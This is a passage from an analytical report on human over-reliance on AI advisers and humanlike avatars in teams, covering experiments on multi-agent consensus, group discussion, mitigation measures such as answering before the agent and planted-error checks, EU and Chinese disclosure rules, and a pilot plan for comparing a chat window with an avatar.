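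Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. It rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. Adding advisers also did not consistently increase reliance. The results for three advisers show that agreement among them affected reliance much more than their number did.

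| Task | Switched to the panel's right answer: unanimous / split | Kept a right answer against the panel: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

People who had started with the right answer about income kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs contradicted them, but 60% of the time when one AI disagreed with the other two. Dissent also made people less likely to adopt the majority's answer when it was right. Accuracy did not improve when five advisers split three to two, and some participants said that disagreement confused them.

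Following a unanimous panel is partly sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are right about 93% of the time when they agree. But the models in this experiment had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors. When people's first answer on income conflicted with a unanimous panel, they usually switched, but their final answers were right only 57% of the time.

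Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. Advisers who share errors are unanimously wrong more often than independent advisers, and previous experiments suggest that people often treat related signals as independent. Some disagreement is normal even in a good panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A team has more reason for concern if nobody ever disagrees with the agent than if somebody often does.

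Buying a second agent from another supplier may not restore independence, because models from different companies can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. These models are old by now, and newer ones may share fewer errors or make fewer overall.

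The timing of agreement among agents can matter too. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people each discussed a factual statement and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. Some people faced disagreement from all three agents throughout, and others from only one. In a "diffusion" condition, one agent disagreed at first, and the other two joined it one after the other.

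On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and their confidence also rose quickly. When the agents converted gradually, people's confidence rose later but ended about 0.8 standard deviations higher than with a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

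When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some participants suspected coordination and held to their original view more firmly. Others thought the agents that supported them were just being agreeable, and took the dissenter more seriously. A team could therefore give in to an agent that keeps repeating its advice, or react against it.

Lee and Lee measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate, so their results show influence but not over-reliance. Three opposing agents can also give more reasons than one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the agents' agreement from the effect of their arguments. All the agents appeared only as text.

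In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, 88 of the 348 participants saw the three AI advisers with photographs of people, names and a conversational style. A separate check confirmed that these advisers seemed more human. The humanlike presentation made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance in any task. In the income task, for example, people kept a correct answer against the panel's advice 43% of the time with the humanlike advisers and 38% without them.

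On the income task, however, people who felt more pressure from the humanlike panel also switched to its answers more often (correlation 0.42), and one of them found an adviser called William "a bit pushy". The other two tasks showed no such link, so this one may be a coincidence. The researchers recruited these 88 people separately from the comparison group, so chance differences between the groups could hide a small effect. A still photograph beside text is also a much weaker social presence than a figure that speaks in a meeting. Overall, the study is evidence against a large effect of faces on people who decide alone, but it provides little evidence about teams.

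### Agents as members of the group

An agent can also influence a group without giving advice, by changing the words people use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this in groups of 24 made up of people and language-model agents in different proportions. In each of 40 rounds, everyone met a random partner online, and both wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw what the other had written and earned more money the more similar their sentences were.

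| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher than with no agents |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 0.725, or about 4% higher |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while larger numbers disrupted agreement until agents formed a clear majority. When agents made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than agents moved towards the people's. Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with 75% agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and people were less satisfied with the result.

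The agents' advantage came from their similarity to each other. As copies of one model, they described the shape in similar ways from the start, and they changed their wording less than people did. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round, people agreed more among themselves, and the agents had less influence. Agents instructed to keep their own wording had more influence on the ideas in the final description but weakened agreement.

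After the game, people reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Their willingness was 0.463 points lower on a five-point scale when they judged the partner to be an AI. But it was higher when the description was close to what the rest of the group was writing, whoever had written it.

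That penalty is a correlation. The researchers didn't tell people which partners were AI, and stilted wording may have led people both to guess "AI" and to dislike the description. In the group with 75% agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI, but that group contained only six people.

A larger problem is that the study seems, from its participant counts, to have run only one group of 24 for each share of agents, so the dip in agreement at one-third might reflect that particular group rather than its share of agents. The shape also had no correct description, and the study paid people for matching their partners, so adopting an agent's words was a good strategy and not over-reliance. An ordinary team with one agent among seven people has about the same share of agents as the 12.5% group, where the agents adapted to the people at least as much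 as the people adapted to them. The agents wrote text and had no avatars.

A single agent can change how a small team works even if nobody recognises it as an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about wilderness survival, an ethical dilemma or a film plot. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents under ordinary names, and participants didn't know that any AI was involved. The agents were either supportive (agreeing with and encouraging others) or contrarian (questioning what the group said).

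People identified only 30.8% of their AI teammates as AI and mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI, so their suspicions were hardly better than guesses. Yet the agents' manner had clear effects. With one contrarian agent, people felt less safe speaking up than in all-human groups, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and independent raters judged the discussion worse. With one supportive agent, the raters judged the discussion better, though their scores presumably also reflected the agent's own messages. These results held after the researchers accounted for how well people detected the agents.

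The contrarian agent still helped in the survival task, which had an expert answer. People from groups with one such agent improved their own rankings by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups. The other two tasks showed no comparable gain. A team that judged the agents by how pleasant the meeting felt would have preferred the supportive one, which would have been a mistake for at least the survival task.

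The experiment by Yan and colleagues indicates that a team's awareness of an agent doesn't reliably predict the agent's influence, because people can respond to its tone and disagreement without thinking about what it is. The researchers did not make the agents give wrong answers, so they didn't measure how errors spread. Their agents were also hidden and had no faces, whereas an office team normally knows that its avatar is an AI.

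### Two ways for bias to travel

An agent's bias may be its own or come from the team. For example, an agent might habitually favour well-known suppliers, and the team might start to do so too. In the second case, colleagues doubt a young supplier, and the agent picks up that doubt from their meeting notes and presents it as analysis in its next report. The team then mistakes its own prejudice for independent confirmation. Both kinds of bias differ from prejudice against the avatar itself, such as the lower payments to Johanna.

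There is some direct evidence that people adopt an agent's slant. In the video calls with Lisa, one pair took up a theme that the agent had introduced in private, without seeming to notice where it came from. In the description game, people stopped making comparisons with animals and objects and adopted the agents' geometric vocabulary. Neither case involved a harmful prejudice, but both show that an agent can change what people talk about as well as which answer they choose.

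Relying more on a biased system doesn't always make decisions less fair. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups followed COMPAS, which earlier research had found unfair, more than individuals did. But the groups' decisions were fairer by one criterion, which compares how accurate decisions are for defendants of different races. Discussion may have corrected some unfairness while it increased reliance. Other definitions of fairness could give a different result.

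Spiro tested whether bias passes from AI to people in a setting outside the laboratory. The study took 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and compared the community's forecasts before the release with those from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved towards the answers that language models gave. But both people and models tend to move towards the truth as evidence accumulates, and after Spiro adjusted for this, the models' estimated influence was too small to distinguish from zero (coefficient 0.023, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073).

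That is weak evidence that no bias was passed on, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Three months after the launch, many forecasters may not have been using ChatGPT. They were also unusually skilled, and clearly more accurate than the models in the study. An office team with less expertise and more deadlines could well be easier to influence.

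The evidence about the team's own prejudice is more indirect. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters' errors across five topics resembled those of the models (correlation 0.87), which would fit the idea that models learn human biases from their training text. But a correlation based on five topics is very uncertain, and after ChatGPT it was slightly negative. Lisa's tendency to side with whoever expressed the stronger view is a closer example, because that person could have mistaken a repetition of their own opinion for an independent judgement.

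*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) examines this kind of loop, and Chen and colleagues cite the article as evidence that AI can influence human judgement. In a team, any of several people can start the loop, because the agent reads what they write and then addresses them all. Through the agent, one manager's dislike of a supplier can reach colleagues who would have discounted it if they had heard it from the manager.

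A team can find out where its agent's bias comes from by giving the agent the same case in a fresh session, without the team's notes or earlier conversations. If the agent still favours the well-known supplier, the bias comes from the model or its standing instructions. If the preference disappears, the agent probably got it from the team.

### From a realistic face to a team's mistakes

The claim that realistic avatars make teams too open to AI influence depends on several assumptions. A realistic avatar would have to make people trust the agent more, that trust would have to make them accept more of its advice, and some of that advice would have to be wrong. The team would then have to pass the errors on, or at least fail to catch them.

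There is fair evidence that an agent's appearance affects how much people say they trust it, but most of it comes from studies in which each person compared several versions of an agent. In the experiment with the travel assistant Otto, each person saw only one version, as a team would, and the experiment found no such effect.

Trust is a weak predictor of what people do. Lee and Nass found that students trusted an animated character most but conformed most to text. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much of £97 to give to charity. Those who had talked to a language model found their adviser more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who had talked to a person. Yet donations did not differ among these two groups and a third that had no adviser. The human and AI advisers recommended almost the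 same amount, about £36, so the result is evidence about persuasion in general. Even advice that people found convincing didn't change how much they gave. But a donation is a matter of personal values, and people may defer more on a technical question.

Whether people who accept more of an agent's advice also accept more of its wrong advice depends on how well they tell good advice from bad. The health chatbots in India show that a friendly manner can raise acceptance of wrong answers in particular, but those chatbots had no faces. When Tsuchiya and Baba added faces to their panels, the faces had no significant effect on whether people resisted wrong advice. The best available evidence for this link therefore concerns what the agent says and how it presents itself, not its looks.

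If several people over-rely on the same agent and most of them accept the same wrong answer, a vote among them can't correct it, whatever the agent looks like. Discussion may not correct it either, since groups predicting whether people would reoffend followed wrong recommendations more often than individuals did.

None of the studies cited here has fully tested whether a realistic avatar leads a team to over-rely on an agent. The researchers in Pisa put an avatar into escape-room teams but didn't count how much wrong advice each team accepted. Westby and colleagues gave teams false clues and varied the agent's voice, but the agent had no face. Johnson and colleagues gave Lisa a cartoon face and moved her around the screen but never changed how she looked. Tsuchiya and Baba compared advisers with and without faces, but their participants worked alone. A realistic avatar could still be what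 pushes a team over the 50% threshold, but that is only a hypothesis at present. There is better evidence for concern about the agent's accuracy and the way colleagues use its advice.

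## How to limit over-reliance on a humanlike agent

The best-supported way to limit over-reliance is to have people record their own answer before they see the agent's. There is less evidence for changing the avatar, unless the change helps people see when the agent is likely to be wrong. Most of the experiments involved people working alone with text, so a team that adopts one of these measures should test it with its own agent.

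### Changing the avatar

A designer can start by removing features that suggest abilities the agent lacks. Eyes that follow the speaker suggest the agent can see the slides, and a familiar face at every meeting suggests it remembers the last one. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can redesign people's tendency to anthropomorphise, so a countermeasure has to target a specific feature, a capability of the model or a rule for its use.

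None of the experiments cited here measured whether people accept wrong advice less often when an agent's appearance better matches its ability. A closer match would probably make the agent less engaging. It is also hard to achieve, because the same agent may summarise a meeting perfectly but get the deadlines wrong, and one face can't convey both levels of ability.

There is stronger evidence for having the agent show uncertainty. In the simulated periscope task, students were much better at telling right advice from wrong when the agent's voice rose on the doubtful part of an answer than when it spoke in a monotone. For someone with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, that improvement would mean accepting about 1% of wrong answers instead of about 15%.

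That voice signalled every error, which an office agent can't do. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and expresses doubt about seven of the wrong answers and nine of the right ones. A team that checks only the doubtful answers has 16 to check instead of 100, but it accepts the other three errors. If the team used to catch nine of the ten errors by reading everything, it now misses three instead of one. The team should therefore compare the agent's expressed doubt with the outcomes of past cases before relying on it.

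Reminders that the agent is artificial are easy to add but probably weak, since flattery from a computer pleased people even when they knew it was preprogrammed. Díaz and colleagues also cite evidence that people anthropomorphise systems even after being told explicitly what they are dealing with. People in an office already know the avatar is software and soon stop noticing a label that never changes. A notice such as "this agent misdated three of its last 20 deadlines" would at least give them information they can use, although this too needs testing.

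The last change is to remove the avatar from the screen when the team starts to decide, leaving its written advice and sources. This could help the team focus on the content. Students in Shenzhen spent less time on the conversation beside a human face than beside an icon, and Díaz and colleagues cite research in which too much humanlikeness distracted people and reduced their sense of control. The avatar should disappear automatically, because the pairs who worked with Lisa rarely sent her out themselves. But the team can't ask follow-up questions after that, and the advice may already have shaped everyone's opinion. Text can also be persuasive, as Lee and Nass found.

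### Answering before the agent speaks

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to make themselves think before they act. Designers of AI systems call these cognitive forcing functions. In a meeting, the chair can read out the question and have everyone write down an answer and how sure they are before the agent speaks. They should do this privately, because otherwise the first confident person may influence the rest as the agent would have.

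*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, summarises the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. In one-off decisions, delaying the advice or making people commit to an answer first reduced this bias more reliably than explanations did. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The randomised experiment with trainee teachers also supports having people answer first.

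Forcing people to think doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three interventions meant to force them to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such interventions may have made automation bias worse, and reports of "alert fatigue" among physicians.

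*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. This significantly reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. A team should therefore save private answers for decisions in which an error would have serious consequences. It is reasonable to ask five people for two minutes each when the team is choosing a supplier, but not every time it approves a meeting summary.

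In a conversation, a persuasive agent can also talk someone out of a sound answer they had already committed to. The evidence from one-off decisions doesn't cover this. One precaution is to keep the written answers and ask anyone who changes their mind which new fact persuaded them. If their only reason is that the agent sounded sure, the team should look for evidence before deciding.

### An agent that argues the minority case

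Once people have their own answers, an agent can challenge the most popular one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* with 48 Koreans in 12 groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and a "junior", and the junior expected the seniors to decide whether the junior received a bonus of 5,000 won. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The background information they were given led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior an ambitious one. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o challenged the emerging consensus about every eight messages.

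With the agent, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. The juniors' satisfaction rose most, but they remained less satisfied than the seniors. Workload and how safe people felt speaking up did not change significantly. The tasks had no right answers and the researchers relied on questionnaires, so the experiment can't show that the decisions were better.

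*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 96 people in 24 groups. Several of the juniors' scores with AI counterarguments match the 2025 study's to the second decimal place, so the larger study probably includes the original 12 groups and is not an independent replication.

In one study, juniors in some groups could privately send the agent an objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The juniors' sense of safety was 3.17 out of 7 in these discussions, compared with 4.25 without an agent. Seniors found objections easy to dismiss when they seemed to come from software, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the whole study, about 80% of final decisions still followed the seniors' preferences. An agent can raise its own questions, but if it presents a quiet colleague's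 objection as its own, the others may discount it.

A contrarian agent helped people with the survival task set by Yan and colleagues, which is some evidence that disagreement improves accuracy. But that agent argued with people, whereas limiting over-reliance requires counterarguments against the team's own agent. A second model used to supply them may share the first one's blind spots, and if its objections are weak, the recommendation may look better tested than it is.

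### A named person who checks

Somebody has to check the agent's work before it leaves the team. The team should name that person, or each colleague may assume that another has checked it.

A second opinion alone can make matters worse. In the invented example with 100 recommendations, people with the avatar accepted 74 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Suppose a checker reviews those 88 and, like the chat-window users, rejects 20% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. The checker would correct about 10 errors but overturn about 15 right answers. A checker who has doubts should therefore look at the contract or the data before changing anything.

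The simulations by Berger and colleagues suggest that it also helps if the checker hasn't seen the agent's answer, although some cases will mislead both the checker and the agent.

The explanation studies in *AI Watchdog* suggest that checking an agent's work should be easier than redoing it. For instance, an agent can link each figure to its source. The paper also cites research in which people were better at verifying and correcting an AI's data analysis when the system split it into editable steps and assumptions. Even so, checking 40 outputs a week at five minutes each takes more than three hours, and a busy checker may begin to skim. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* offers a useful standard for review, although it concerns published text. It requires a reviewer to have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, not just the spelling.

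### Planted errors

Planting known errors in the agent's work shows whether a checker who finds nothing for a month has a good agent or has stopped looking. It may also keep people alert if they know that any answer could be a test, though this benefit is less certain. Dratsch and colleagues used wrong suggestions to measure radiologists' over-reliance, but they didn't test whether regular planted errors reduce it.

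Ten planted errors are enough for a rough test of a checker, and a team could investigate whenever the checker misses four or more. Someone who catches 90% of errors has only about a 1% chance of missing that many, while someone who catches half has an 83% chance.

A planted error could reach a client, so one person needs to keep a list of the errors and remove any that remain before the work goes out. The checks can also feel like a trap, so a manager should use the results to improve the procedure and keep them out of performance reviews. The errors should vary, because people who only ever find wrong dates will learn to check only dates.

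### How technology workers handle the hazards

Someone has to write and update these rules. Díaz and colleagues interviewed 30 technology workers in the United States and found that many had no such guidance. The study appeared in December 2025, but its seven focus groups met in October and November 2023 and mostly discussed the text chatbots of the time.

They described six hazards of humanlike AI:

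- extra work to manage it
- misplaced trust in its output
- content realistic enough to deceive people
- worse service and less human contact
- unequal knowledge of AI among users
- the replacement of workers

A content manager said that fluent answers made errors harder to spot. One chatbot had suggested an article on cleaning a microwave's filter, but the manager said people have to throw the filter away instead. An engineer had received a computer command that would have been "horribly dangerous" to run.

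People noticed the hazards closest to their own jobs. Of 35 quotations about abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers, while communications staff worried more about factual errors that could damage a brand. This is a reason to have people from several roles inspect an avatar before launch, since engineers alone would probably miss some problems.

In practice, the workers improvised by checking facts, relying on quality-control colleagues or pressing their employers for a policy. One engineer still used programming forums for nearly all error tracking. A policy analyst described rewriting processes almost weekly, and had left an earlier job because the company couldn't keep up with forged documents. Another engineer warned that guidelines written for one version of a model may not apply to the next. A team can at least record which model version its rules and error tests apply to.

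The focus groups show what these workers feared and did, but not how often humanlike features cause harm or whether the workers' precautions helped. None of the agents the participants described had a face.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, including agents and avatars, to make sure people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule also protects professional users. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only the machine-readable marking of content from older systems. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes that the EU has postponed most of the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left Article 50 largely untouched.

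Disclosure should help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) published on 20 July 2026. Calling the agent an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or services that may create emotional attachment. It also warns about "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a familiar notice. The guidelines become applicable only after their formal adoption in all languages, as the European Commission (2026) states in an accompanying communication, but the legal duty to disclose does not depend on that adoption.

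Article 50 can reach workplace agents, but the guidelines exempt many of them because users can obviously tell they are dealing with AI. The guidelines count an internal assistant as obvious if its users are properly trained, AI-literate staff who know they are using AI, but not realistic avatars or voices in virtual reality that users may not easily distinguish from people. An avatar like Johanna, which trained staff meet in a virtual office, has features of both examples. A visible "AI" label is so easy to add that a company gains almost nothing by claiming the exemption. Clients who join a call with the agent also need to know it is AI, and they haven't had the staff's training.

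The supplier is usually the provider, but a company also becomes a provider if it has an agent developed and puts it into service under its own name. A convincing video clone of a boss may count as a deepfake, which the company using it must label. The Commission cites emotion recognition at work as an example of a practice the Act can prohibit, so a company should be very wary of an avatar that reads colleagues' moods from their faces.

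China's measures on humanlike interactive AI are stricter about emotional dependence but apply to fewer workplaces. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued them on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and they took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must tell people that they are interacting with AI, display a prominent reminder if someone shows signs of excessive dependence, and prompt users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also make it easy to leave, and they may not aim to replace human contact or induce dependence.

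The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character and provide continuous emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants that don't provide such interaction, and they don't cover agents that a company uses only in-house. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* made the same point about in-house agents under the December 2025 draft. A product sold to the public as a work assistant could still fall under the measures if it also offered companionship. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, a separate draft on digital humans, which closed for comment on 6 May 2026, also concerns services to the public.

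Neither set of rules requires a company to measure how much wrong advice its staff accept, so an agent can comply with both even if its team approves everything it produces.

### When to keep the avatar

A humanlike agent can be easier to use and more engaging. Some of the workers interviewed by Díaz and colleagues found conversational AI intuitive, and one product manager thought people became more comfortable with AI as it grew more human and relatable. Díaz and colleagues also cite research in which humanlike features improved emotional connection and helped people calibrate their trust. But one designer's company had found little demand from users for more humanlike output, so a team shouldn't assume that its members want an agent with a face.

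Faster uptake could justify an avatar if people would otherwise ignore a useful agent. Suppose colleagues are right 65% of the time without the agent, and that half the team would use it through a chat window but 80% would use it through an avatar. Suppose also that users accept its advice at the same rates as in the invented example.

| | Chat window | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the team that uses the agent | 50% | 80% |
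| Average accuracy if the agent is right 80% of the time | 71.5% | 77% |
| Average accuracy if the agent is right 60% of the time | 70.5% | 67% |

Because of the extra uptake, the agent needs to be only about 68% accurate, rather than about 76%, for the avatar to improve results. The avatar still does harm if the agent is inaccurate, because more people then accept more of its mistakes.

The Shenzhen students said they were more willing to use a chatbot with a human face, but stated intentions are weak evidence of what a team will do after a month. A company should keep the avatar if it measurably increases useful work without a material rise in over-reliance. It should also try cheaper ways to get people to use the agent, such as an hour's training or a cartoon figure.

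### A pilot plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical company with ten teams of six that wants to compare a chat window with a realistic avatar. Both interfaces run on the same model, and the teams use whatever safeguards the company intends to keep.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Five randomly chosen teams start with the avatar and five with the chat window. They swap after four weeks. |
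| Dates | 25 January to 19 February 2027, and 22 February to 19 March 2027 |
| Test cases | Each person gets five old cases a day, or 100 with each version. The agent's advice is wrong in ten of each 100. |
| Main measure | Share of the wrong advice that each team accepts |
| Other measures | Right advice accepted, time per case, voluntary use of the agent, trust and distrust, and anonymous ratings of attachment |

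At three minutes per case, the test takes each person ten hours over the eight weeks. The company should tell staff beforehand that some of the advice will be deliberately wrong, and show them afterwards which cases had the wrong advice.

The sixty people count as ten observations, one for each team's difference between the two versions. If those differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ten teams give an 80% chance of detecting an average rise in over-reliance of 15 points. If the standard deviation is 20, the company needs about 16 teams. If each team kept the same version throughout and the teams' over-reliance rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the company would need 34 teams instead of ten.

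If ten in every 100 answers are wrong, a 15-point rise in the share of wrong answers people accept means 1.5 more accepted errors per 100 answers. The company in this example treats that as the most it could tolerate, but one that handles medical records should set a lower limit and recruit more teams. The example company keeps the avatar only if the 95% confidence interval excludes a 15-point rise and people either use the agent more or make better decisions with it. With ten teams and a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval extends about 11 points either side of the average, so the observed average rise has to be below about 4 points. If the result is unclear, the company uses the chat window instead.

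The stopping rule applies after two weeks with each version, when each team has judged 30 pieces of wrong advice. A team that has accepted 15 or more stops using that version, because a majority vote can't correct errors that most members accept. A team that accepts 30% of wrong advice on average has about a 2% chance of reaching this limit, and one that accepts 60% has about a 90% chance. These figures treat the judgements as independent, so false alarms will be somewhat more common in practice. The final analysis should still include results from teams that stop early. A team that reaches the limit with both versions needs a more accurate agent or better checking, regardless of how the agent looks.

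A company with only one team can't use this plan to compare versions reliably, but it can use the same limit to decide when to stop.

The company runs a two-week retest after every model update, using new cases and mistakes that the new model has made. The same limit of 15 out of 30 applies to each team. If the supplier updates the model on Monday 3 May 2027, the retest runs until Friday 14 May. Until it ends, the named checker reviews everything the agent produces. The company also schedules a retest for 6 September 2027, even if the supplier announces no update, because people's habits may change once they are used to the avatar.
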